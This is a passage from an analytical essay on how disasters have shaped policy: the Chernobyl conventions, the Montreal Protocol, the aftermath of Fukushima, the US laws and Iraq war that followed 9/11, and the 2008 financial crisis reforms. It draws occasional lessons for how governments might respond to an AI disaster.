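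The notification convention is still in force, but a case in 2017 bore out Italy's objection. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone.

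### Who made the reactors safer

The Soviet Union changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining RBMK reactors, which made the same accident much less likely. In 1996 an international conference in Vienna judged that a repeat of the accident was no longer practically possible. It also found that work on other design weaknesses was lagging because the countries concerned could not afford it. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs because the European Union made closure a condition of membership, a kind of pressure that neither convention provides.

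Plant operators also formed the London-based World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which first met in Moscow in May 1989. Its members review one another's plants and share reports of problems, on the model of INPO. Getting Soviet and Western operators to exchange information before the Cold War ended was an achievement, but unlike INPO, WANO is not backed by a regulator. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when the accident happened there in 2011.

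A treaty on reactor safety itself took much longer. IAEA staff had argued for one since the 1960s, but Fischer says their arguments "fell on deaf ears" for many years. Germany's environment minister proposed one again in 1991. Governments opened the Convention on Nuclear Safety for signature in 1994, and it came into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion. Each member must have a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power, and must license and inspect its plants. It must also review existing plants and close any that it cannot bring up to standard. But the treaty sets out principles rather than detailed technical standards, and each government judges its own plants. The main pressure to comply comes from meetings where members examine one another's reports.

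### Ozone from 1974 to 1985

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability was dangerous, because CFCs would drift up unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

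This was a prediction, since nobody had measured any loss. The manufacturers argued that governments should wait for proof, and changes in the scientific estimates helped their case. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop if credible evidence showed harm. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely.

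Diplomacy continued slowly under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep working towards a protocol with limits, aiming for 1987.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published the measurements that revealed the ozone hole. By 1984 the October ozone layer above their station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, a loss that no model had come close to predicting.

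### The Montreal Protocol

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It came into force on 1 January 1989, three and a half years after the discovery of the ozone hole and more than fourteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Developing countries could delay these steps for ten years.

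Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputed the common view that the hole frightened governments into acting. He wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators left the hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it, and relied on models of gradual worldwide loss. The dates support his claim about the science. Scientists in Antarctica were still taking the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and NASA announced the results two weeks later. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still made precaution seem reasonable, even if nobody mentioned it during the negotiations. They could both be right, since the hole probably made governments more willing to agree to large cuts, but it did not start the negotiations or set their deadline.

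DuPont's position had changed in 1986. An industry group it belonged to endorsed an international limit that September, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The new chemicals would cost several times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap. A lawsuit had also put the US Environmental Protection Agency under a deadline to decide on new rules, so DuPont faced the prospect of American limits that would not apply to its foreign competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too.

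Before Montreal, DuPont had only candidate substitutes for CFCs, which still needed safety tests and factories, though people often describe it as already having profitable ones. It supported limiting the growth of CFCs, but not halving them. In early March 1988 its chairman still refused a request from US senators to stop production. DuPont gave in later that month, after an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere as well. The treaty and the substitutes helped bring each other about in equal measure.

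The treaty was also more contested than it looks now. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration fought over it into the summer of 1987, and the interior secretary reportedly favoured having people wear hats and sunglasses instead. George Shultz, the secretary of state, backed strong limits, and Reagan sided with him. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, brokered the compromises with Europe and Japan.

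Two features of the protocol did much to make it last. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, so each new member made it more costly to be an outsider. And the members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounted for at least half of their total consumption. A tighter limit then bound everyone, with no new round of ratification. (Adding a new chemical to the list did require ratification.)

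This second feature mattered because the cuts agreed in 1987 were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every country has since joined, and the use of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 98%. In 2018 scientists noticed that someone was making a banned CFC again. Others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions dropped within about two years. Of the two cases, only the ozone hole led to decisive action, and that took until the early 1990s.

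### Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese authorities rated the accident at level 7, the top of the international scale and the same rating as Chernobyl, although it released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. The IAEA was larger and better funded than in 1986, and its head proposed that international teams check one in ten of the world's reactors over three years. Several countries with large nuclear industries resisted, and in September 2011 the members adopted an Action Plan that only encouraged governments to invite such reviews. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration instead.

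One reason is that most of the fallout blew out over the Pacific, so few governments faced angry citizens of their own. Another is that the easy treaties already existed. Everyone had wanted to know about Chernobyl sooner, and governments give up little by agreeing to warn each other. (An emergency channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China discussed in 2026, would be a similar agreement.) After Fukushima, the remaining gap was binding safety rules, which governments had also avoided in 1986.

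Individual governments did far more after Fukushima. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, whose 2013 rules required existing plants to meet stricter standards before restarting. These national measures addressed the danger more directly than the 1986 conventions had, even though the accident failed to produce a strong treaty response.

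### Five conditions for a treaty

AI governance researchers who compared these cases suggest that a warning shot leads to a treaty when five conditions already hold. They conclude that AI would do badly on these conditions because it has no body like the IAEA, its failures are hard to trace and the leading countries are rivals. The table applies the conditions to each decision based on what was true at the time.

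| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone, 1987 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, UNEP and the Vienna Convention | Yes, a stronger IAEA |
| Clear attribution | The source, yes; the cause, only partly | Not yet for the hole | Yes |
| Cross-border harm | Yes, across Europe | Predicted for the whole world, barely measured | Very little |
| Political alignment | On warnings, yes; on safety rules, no | Yes, but only in the last months | No |
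| Available solutions | Yes, the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Partly; many substitutes were years away | Yes, existing standards that could have become binding |
| Result | Two narrow treaties | A treaty with binding cuts | A voluntary plan |

Of the proposed conditions for decisive action, a clearly established cause has the least support in these cases. At the review meeting in August 1986, Soviet experts spoke with unusual frankness but still put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators. The IAEA's advisers did not shift more of it to the reactor's design until 1992. Governments adopted the conventions anyway, because a duty to warn neighbours does not depend on why a reactor exploded. When they agreed the Montreal Protocol, nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole. Fukushima had the clearest cause of the three disasters but did not lead to a treaty.

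The political alignment condition comes close to restating the result, because our main evidence that the politics were favourable is that a treaty followed. An observer watching Reagan's officials argue in early 1987 could not have said that the condition was met.

The researchers chose cases with different outcomes, and they call their list a rough map, not a way to predict. But they drew the conditions from the same few cases the conditions are supposed to explain. Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, so some pattern will fit any four or five events.

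Lists drawn from other cases offer a partial check on the five conditions. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, studied the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. It also concluded that crises lead to lasting rules where coordinating institutions already exist, so that condition is the best supported of the five. Its other findings fit less well. It expects the best results when harm falls equally on all the major powers, but Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union badly and the United States hardly at all.

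A better test would use a case that neither group picked. In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel sent tonnes of pesticide into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream in Germany. The source was obvious, the harm crossed borders, an international commission for the river had existed since 1950, and the governments agreed on what to do. All five conditions seem to hold, which would predict a treaty, but the governments adopted a non-binding programme in 1987 instead. Pollution in the Rhine then fell sharply, though some of the decline had started earlier, and salmon eventually returned.

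## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. American officials also took the disaster as a warning of something worse, perhaps an attack with biological or nuclear weapons. The United States began to act within days. It could act alone, whereas the treaties that followed Chernobyl and the ozone hole had needed the consent of many governments.

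### Five laws in under fifteen months

| Law | House vote | Senate vote | Signed | Days after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 420–1 | 98–0 | 18 September 2001 | 7 |
| Patriot Act | 357–66 | 98–1 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 410–9 | voice vote | 19 November 2001 | 69 |
| Authorisation of force against Iraq | 296–133 | 77–23 | 16 October 2002 | 400 |
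| Homeland Security Act | 295–132 | 90–9 | 25 November 2002 | 440 |

Congress passed the authorization for the use of military force without a committee stage (Grimmett, 2006, *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*). On 12 September the White House sent congressional leaders a draft that covered the attackers and also "any future acts of terrorism or aggression". The leaders cut the second part. The final text allows force against those who the president determines carried out or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against it because she thought the wording was too vague.

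The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, and the Taliban government that had sheltered al-Qaeda fell by December. This measure targeted the source of the attacks more directly than any other, but it succeeded only partly. Bin Laden escaped, and American forces did not kill him until 2011, in Pakistan. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

The Patriot Act widened the government's surveillance and search powers. The House Judiciary Committee had approved its own version 36–0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to what the administration wanted, and many members voted on the new version without reading it. The aviation law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors. The Department of Homeland Security then absorbed the TSA and 21 other agencies.

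### What was already in the drawer

Congress could pass the Patriot Act this fast partly because much of its content predated the attacks. Federal agents investigating ordinary crimes could already get "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Section 206 of the Act extended them to foreign-intelligence cases, and Section 215 let investigators demand "any tangible thing" on a lower standard of proof, according to Liu (2016), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service. The Clinton administration had asked in 2000 for clearer powers to log internet traffic. A House committee had approved money-laundering rules similar to the Act's that year, and Congress had dropped a clause on secret searches from a bill about methamphetamine. Joe Biden, then a senator, said the Bush administration's bill was essentially one he had drafted after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

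The Department of Justice's *The USA PATRIOT Act* describes the law as "modest, incremental changes" to existing principles. That description is fair for many sections, including the one on roving wiretaps. In 2003 the department told Congress how it had used the new powers in cases unrelated to terrorism. A spokesman quoted by The Washington Times (2003) said the department would use any available tool, within reason, "to prosecute violations of any law". Use of the secret-search power spread furthest beyond terrorism. In fiscal year 2013 federal courts reported 11,129 requests for searches with delayed notice, of which 51 concerned terrorism.

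The Department of Homeland Security had a similar history. In early 2001, a national commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had recommended a single homeland security agency, to little effect. Bush opposed creating a department until June 2002, when Congress was hearing embarrassing testimony about warnings the FBI had missed.

### From the attacks to Baghdad

Iraq had no part in the attacks, but some of the people running the Pentagon had wanted to remove its ruler, Saddam Hussein, for years. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had signed a 1998 letter urging President Clinton to do it. Later that year Congress made regime change official American policy, but it funded only help for Iraqi opposition groups. Bush's first Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, recalled that Iraq was on the agenda at the new administration's first national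 security meeting, in January 2001. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, preferred tighter sanctions, and nobody had yet persuaded Bush to invade.

According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, Rumsfeld's instinct on the afternoon of the attacks was to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as bin Laden. The next day Bush asked his counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, to look for an Iraqi connection, and within a week Clarke's office replied that it had found no compelling case for one. At Camp David on 15 September, Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq. Powell objected, and Bush decided to attack Afghanistan first.

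The advocates of war with Iraq failed at first, but they did better once the Taliban were collapsing. In late November Bush told Rumsfeld to update the war plan for Iraq. By then someone had posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people, and Vice-President Dick Cheney was preoccupied with the idea of a smallpox attack. The advocates now argued that Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before, that it might give them to terrorists, and that after 11 September nobody could wait to find out. This argument required much less proof, because it needed only evidence that Iraq had the weapons, not evidence linking it to the hijackings.

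Intelligence agencies supplied that evidence in October 2002, in an estimate they wrote in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear part, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. Officials mostly left these doubts out of their public statements. Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003 relied on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom the Germans had not let American officers question and who later admitted lying. It also relied on a prisoner's claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons, which he took back in 2004. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began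 on 20 March 2003.

American inspectors then searched Iraq for more than a year and concluded in 2004 that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. The war killed nearly 5,000 American troops. TRT World's *US Senate unanimously endorses repeal of 2002 Iraq invasion authorisation* cites estimates that it also killed hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

Several official inquiries asked how this had happened. The 9/11 Commission found no "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the October estimate, and in 2005 a presidential commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. Neither found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, but neither was then examining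 how officials had used those conclusions. Later inquiries did. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that a policy office under Rumsfeld had briefed the White House on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence agencies did not accept, which he called inappropriate but legal. In 2008 the Senate committee found, over Republican objections, that the intelligence had broadly supported many of the administration's statements about weapons but not its suggestions of a partnership with al-Qaeda. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had joined the invasion before peaceful options had run out, and had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

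The agencies' mistake and the politicians' exaggeration were separate failures, and each made the other harder to detect. In an August 2003 Washington Post poll, 69% of Americans said Saddam Hussein had probably been personally involved in the attacks.

### The telephone records

Some of the most far-reaching measures involved no vote. In late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Bush authorised this himself and renewed the order every 30 to 45 days. The order was a clear use of emergency power, like the pandemic decrees of 2020 or the export order that took an AI model offline in June 2026.

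The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. From May 2006 the NSA relied on orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time almost always heard only the government's side. The court approved the programme under Section 215, which covers records relevant to an FBI investigation. Analysts could start a search only from a number that NSA officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then trace that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 100 contacts, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

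Almost nobody outside the government knew about the court's reading of the law until 5 June 2013, when the Guardian published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The 9/11 Commission had recommended in 2004 that a board be set up to protect civil liberties, but every seat on it was empty from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the Guardian's story.

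The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to classified files for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), but could not identify a single threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Most of the other information it produced duplicated what the FBI already collected. The board saw no sign that officials had acted in bad faith.

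A majority of the board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Two of the five members disagreed with the majority's conclusions (ABA Journal, *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*) but joined ten of the twelve recommendations (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). A federal appeals court agreed with the majority about Section 215 in May 2015. Congress let the section lapse on 1 June, which the law firm ZwillGen (2015) called the first rollback of surveillance since the attacks. The next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using specific search terms. Bulk collection ended that November, 14 years after it began and 29 months after the public learned of it.

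The replacement did little better. It cost about $100 million and yielded one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019, according to a second study by the board, summarised in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer 2020). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

### Powers that stayed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case for critics of emergency powers than phone records, which are their easiest. Congress passed it in 2008 to put parts of another secret Bush programme on a legal footing. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, including those exchanged with Americans. The government credits it with more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy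 tool has lapsed* (2026). The oversight board, which had harshly criticised the phone records programme, judged in July 2014 that Section 702 had been valuable. But FBI analysts had improperly searched its data for information on Americans, including racial justice protesters, as WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* noted.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after a temporary extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218. Many Democrats had refused to support an extension because of Donald Trump's choice of acting intelligence chief, so the expiry was hardly a considered judgment on the law. It also changed little at first, because existing court orders stay valid until they run out, which allows collection until 17 March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in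 *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by November senior Democrats were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived.

The 2001 authorisation of force has no expiry date and is still law. Congress had narrowed it, and Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that he had also refused a last-minute request to add the words "in the United States". Grimmett notes that the administration still cited it to justify electronic surveillance without court approval. Later presidents applied it to groups that did not exist in 2001. The New Republic's *Senate Moves To Finally Repeal 1991 and 2002 Iraq War Authorizations* lists 13 countries where the government has used it to justify action, including Kenya, the Philippines and Georgia. Congress repealed the separate Iraq authorisation in December 2025, more than two decades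 after the invasion, but left the 2001 one in force.

Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the authorization beyond any reasonable reading. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, considers it "not terribly important today". These views are compatible, because presidents now often claim a constitutional right to order strikes without Congress. Repeal might therefore restrain them less than it would have in 2005.

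### Did any of it prevent another attack?

Stronger cockpit doors are the best candidate for a cost-effective response to the attacks. Before the attacks, crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers, and cockpit doors were flimsy. The aviation law required stronger doors, which airlines had to fit by April 2003. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, against $180 million for armed air marshals. Both figures depend on guesses about attacks that never happened, but even large errors would leave the doors more cost-effective than the marshals. Stronger doors can also keep a pilot out of the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

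Passengers' behaviour changed even faster than the cockpit doors did. Passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and fought back that same morning. Passengers and crew later subdued a man with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in December 2009. Security staff had let both men board. TSA screeners missed banned items in 67 of 70 undercover tests, according to results that became public in 2015.

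Reforms to intelligence sharing also addressed a real cause of the attacks. The CIA knew by early 2000 that two of the future hijackers had reason to be in the United States, but did not properly alert the FBI until August 2001. A "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators inside the FBI then slowed the search for one of them. Courts and officials had built this wall by reading a 1978 law to require that intelligence be the "primary purpose" of surveillance under it, as the Department of Justice told Congress in 2005. The Patriot Act loosened that requirement, and in 2004 Congress also created a national counterterrorism centre and a director of national intelligence. However, the 9/11 Commission found that FBI staff had misunderstood the rules and that the wall need not have stopped them. Training might therefore have fixed much of the problem.

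Conviction counts are inconclusive because they depend on which crimes are included. By May 2004 the Department of Justice had charged 310 people after terrorism investigations, and 179 of them had been convicted. The Washington Post reviewed a later version of the department's list in 2005 and counted 39 convictions for crimes related to terrorism or national security.

The absence of a second attack on that scale is weak evidence that the new measures worked, because the threat may have been smaller than people thought. If such attacks would strike at random once every 30 years on average without government action, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be about 43% (e^(−25/30)). If they would strike once a decade, it would be about 8%. The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the fear, common in 2001, that such attacks would become routine. Reinforced cockpit doors, alert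 passengers and al-Qaeda's loss of its Afghan camps probably did make a repeat much harder. The case for the phone records programme is very weak.

### Which faction a crisis empowers

Buck (2025), in *Lessons from the Iraq War about AI policy*, draws on this history to argue that a shock can give power to a group that was previously one of several, if the event roughly fits that group's outlook. The response to an AI disaster might therefore go well beyond what went wrong. For example, a terrorist's misuse of AI could empower officials who mainly fear that AI systems will seize control. Buck presents this as a possibility, warns that such a group might choose bad policies or carry them out badly, and disclaims any expertise on Iraq.

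The Patriot Act fits the argument well, and so does Iraq, up to a point. But the faction that won in Iraq was more than ready. Its members already ran the Pentagon, and they needed 18 months, a quick victory in Afghanistan and faulty intelligence to get their war. Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, spoke against invading in 2002. (The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that a President Gore would probably have ended up at war with Iraq anyway.)

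Other groups were just as prepared and held office, but they lost because the attacks made their plans look dangerous. In early September 2001 Bush and Mexico's president, Vicente Fox, were negotiating legal status for Mexican workers in the United States, and the attacks halted that effort for years. Republican leaders in the House, with the White House's support, wanted private companies to keep screening airline passengers, but Congress made the screeners federal employees.

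The essay's claim that elites drove the war and that the public had not called for it is weaker. In February 2001, 52% of Americans told Gallup they would favour sending troops to remove Saddam Hussein. By November 2001, months before the administration's public campaign, support had risen to 74%. Officials chose the target and the timing, but most Americans already supported an invasion.

For AI, this makes it hard to predict who would benefit from a warning shot. Officials who want to restrain AI companies could use one, and so could officials who want the military to have better AI before a rival does. Which of them held the relevant posts at the time would matter at least as much as who had the better proposal, since those in charge can ignore even a good one. The State Department spent much of 2002 working with Iraqi exiles on plans for governing the country after Saddam Hussein, but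 the Pentagon took charge of the occupation and largely ignored the plans. In May 2003 the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi army, which left several hundred thousand trained men without work.

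## The financial crisis of 2008

Eighteen days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, Congress approved $700 billion to rescue American banks and stop the panic. It took another 21 months to change the rules under which those banks had got into trouble, to prevent another panic.

Lenders had given mortgages to many people who could not repay them, then packaged the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When American house prices fell, nobody could tell who would bear the losses. Many financial firms also depended on loans they had to renew every few days or weeks, so they could fail as soon as their own lenders grew nervous.

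### Two early warnings

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, raised most of its money in markets that froze in August 2007. In mid-September the public learned that it had asked the Bank of England for help, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government guaranteed the deposits on 17 September, three days after the queues formed. It needed a new law to nationalise the bank in February 2008 and got permanent powers to deal with failing banks a year later.

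In March 2008 the American investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash, and over one weekend officials arranged for its rival JPMorgan Chase to buy it. To make the deal possible, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, lent $28.82 billion to a company it had created to take over some of Bear Stearns's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

Both cases were warning shots for the United States, which had six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman. In late July, Congress gave the government power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the American mortgage market, and officials used that power within six weeks. But nobody had the authority to wind down a large investment bank in an orderly way. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, publicly called for such authority that summer, and Congress did not take it up. The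 Bear Stearns rescue may have made things worse, because many investors concluded that the government would save Lehman too.

### An emergency power from 1932

The Fed normally lends only to banks, but Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed it to help Bear Stearns. Congress added this clause on 21 July 1932, during the Great Depression, as Wheelock recounts in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*. It let the Fed lend to any person or company in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower could not get credit elsewhere and offered satisfactory security. The Fed made 123 such loans in the 1930s, totaling about $1.5 million, and then did not use the clause for more than 70 years.

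Earlier shocks had made the Fed's emergency lending power easier to use. After the stock market crash of 1987, Congress let the Fed accept more kinds of collateral so that it could lend to brokers. Using the power also required the votes of five Fed governors, but after 11 September 2001 Congress allowed fewer in an emergency. That change let the Fed approve the help for Bear Stearns when only four governors were available.

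The Fed could act in days because it did not need a vote in Congress or a public comment period and could create the money it lent. The Congressional Research Service (2015) found that the Fed's lending under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Other agencies also relied on powers they already had, as the table shows.

| Date in 2008 | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Fed agrees to finance the sale of Bear Stearns | Section 13(3), from 1932 |
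| 7 September | Government takes over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A law passed in July 2008 |
| 16 September | Fed offers the insurer AIG up to $85 billion | Section 13(3) |
| 19 September | Treasury guarantees money market funds | A currency fund from 1934 |
| 3 October | Congress approves $700 billion for the banks | New law |
| 14 October | Deposit insurer guarantees new bank debt | An exception in a 1991 law |

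Having a power did not guarantee that officials would use it. They let Lehman file for bankruptcy on 15 September and rescued AIG the next day. The Fed's leaders said that Lehman lacked the security for a loan large enough to save it. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records and argued in 2018 that Lehman had enough, and that officials held back largely because voters and politicians had hated the Bear Stearns rescue. On the day of the bankruptcy, the Fed lent $28 billion to Lehman's securities-dealing subsidiary through a programme it had opened in March, according to Federal Reserve History's *Support for Specific Institutions*. That loan makes the Fed's legal excuse for not saving Lehman look weaker, though it doesn't settle whether a bigger loan would have saved the parent company.

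### The House votes twice

The Fed could lend but could not absorb the banks' losses, so Paulson had to ask Congress for money. On 20 September he sent a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, with a clause that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congressional leaders added oversight, and both presidential candidates backed the revised plan.

The House of Representatives rejected the bailout bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans voted against it, as did 95 Democrats. Many had heard from furious constituents, and an election was five weeks away. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day.

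The Senate then added higher deposit insurance and a collection of tax breaks to the bill and passed it 74–25 on 1 October. The House accepted it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours. The tax breaks won over some members, but the market probably had more influence, because it fell the same afternoon that the House first rejected the bill. Few dangers give legislators such quick feedback, and AI may give less than most, because declining to regulate a model doesn't immediately reduce anyone's savings.

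Paulson changed his plan almost at once, because buying mortgage assets would have been slow and nobody knew how to price them. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead, which it could do because Congress had broadly defined the assets it was allowed to buy. The Congressional Budget Office later put the programme's net cost at roughly $31 billion, a small fraction of what Congress had authorised, because the banks repaid the money and the Treasury made a profit on it. The panic ended, though unemployment still reached 10% a year later.

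### Reform before the inquiry reported

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform, on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure. The House had passed the final version 237–192 and the Senate 60–39, with three Republicans in each chamber voting for it. The Patriot Act had passed almost unopposed, but banking reform had powerful, organised opponents, and by 2010 the emergency was over.

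Congress had also created an official inquiry in 2009, but passed the law without waiting for its findings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported six months later, on 27 January 2011. It concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed, among other things, failures of regulation, reckless management and excessive borrowing. Four of its ten members dissented, as Gura (2011) noted in *Financial crisis panel*. All four were Republican appointees. Three put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed American housing policy.

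Investigating first, as Carter did after Three Mile Island, would have been more orderly, but it would not have produced an agreed account of the causes. By the time the commission reported, Republicans had taken control of the House, where a reform bill would very likely have failed.

Congress could write the law without the inquiry partly because people had been proposing its main elements for years. In 1998 Brooksley Born, a federal regulator, had tried to bring privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) under her agency's supervision, but other officials stopped her. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect borrowers. As Kingdon's account would predict, the law also included measures unrelated to the crisis, such as a requirement that companies disclose whether they use minerals that finance armed groups in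 Congo.

### The missed deadlines

Dodd-Frank left most of the detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted 398 rules that they had to write, most with deadlines. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that by the end of 2011, the deadlines for 200 rules had passed and regulators had finished 51 of those 200 (25.5%). The later figures in the table come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its successors of 2013, 2014 and 2016.

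| July of | Deadlines passed | Rule finished for those deadlines | All required rules finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 221 | 38.5% | 30.9% |
| 2013 | 279 | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| 2014 | 280 | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| 2016 | 271 | 77.5% | 70.3% |

These percentages overstate how many rules were on time. Between July 2013 and July 2014 only one more deadline passed, but the number of deadlines counted as met rose from 107 to 153, so Davis Polk was including rules that regulators had finished late. Of the rules due by the end of 2011, therefore, regulators finished at most about a quarter on time. (The totals in the table also shift a little because the firm revised its count.)

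Some deadlines were unrealistic. Several agencies often had to agree on one text, publish a draft and answer thousands of comments. Courts also made the agencies cautious. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a rule on the election of company directors because the regulator had analysed its economic effects badly.

Several of the main provisions took much longer than Congress had planned.

| Provision | When it began to bind |
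|---|---|
| Lenders must check that mortgage borrowers can repay | January 2014 |
| The Volcker rule limits banks' trading for their own profit | July 2015 |
| Firms that package mortgages must keep part of the risk, with a broad exemption for safer loans | December 2015 |
| Dealers in derivatives based on single shares or loans must register | Late 2021 |
| Listed companies must recover executives' bonuses after accounting errors | December 2023 |
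| Limits on bankers' pay that rewards excessive risk | Due in 2011; still unfinished in 2025 |

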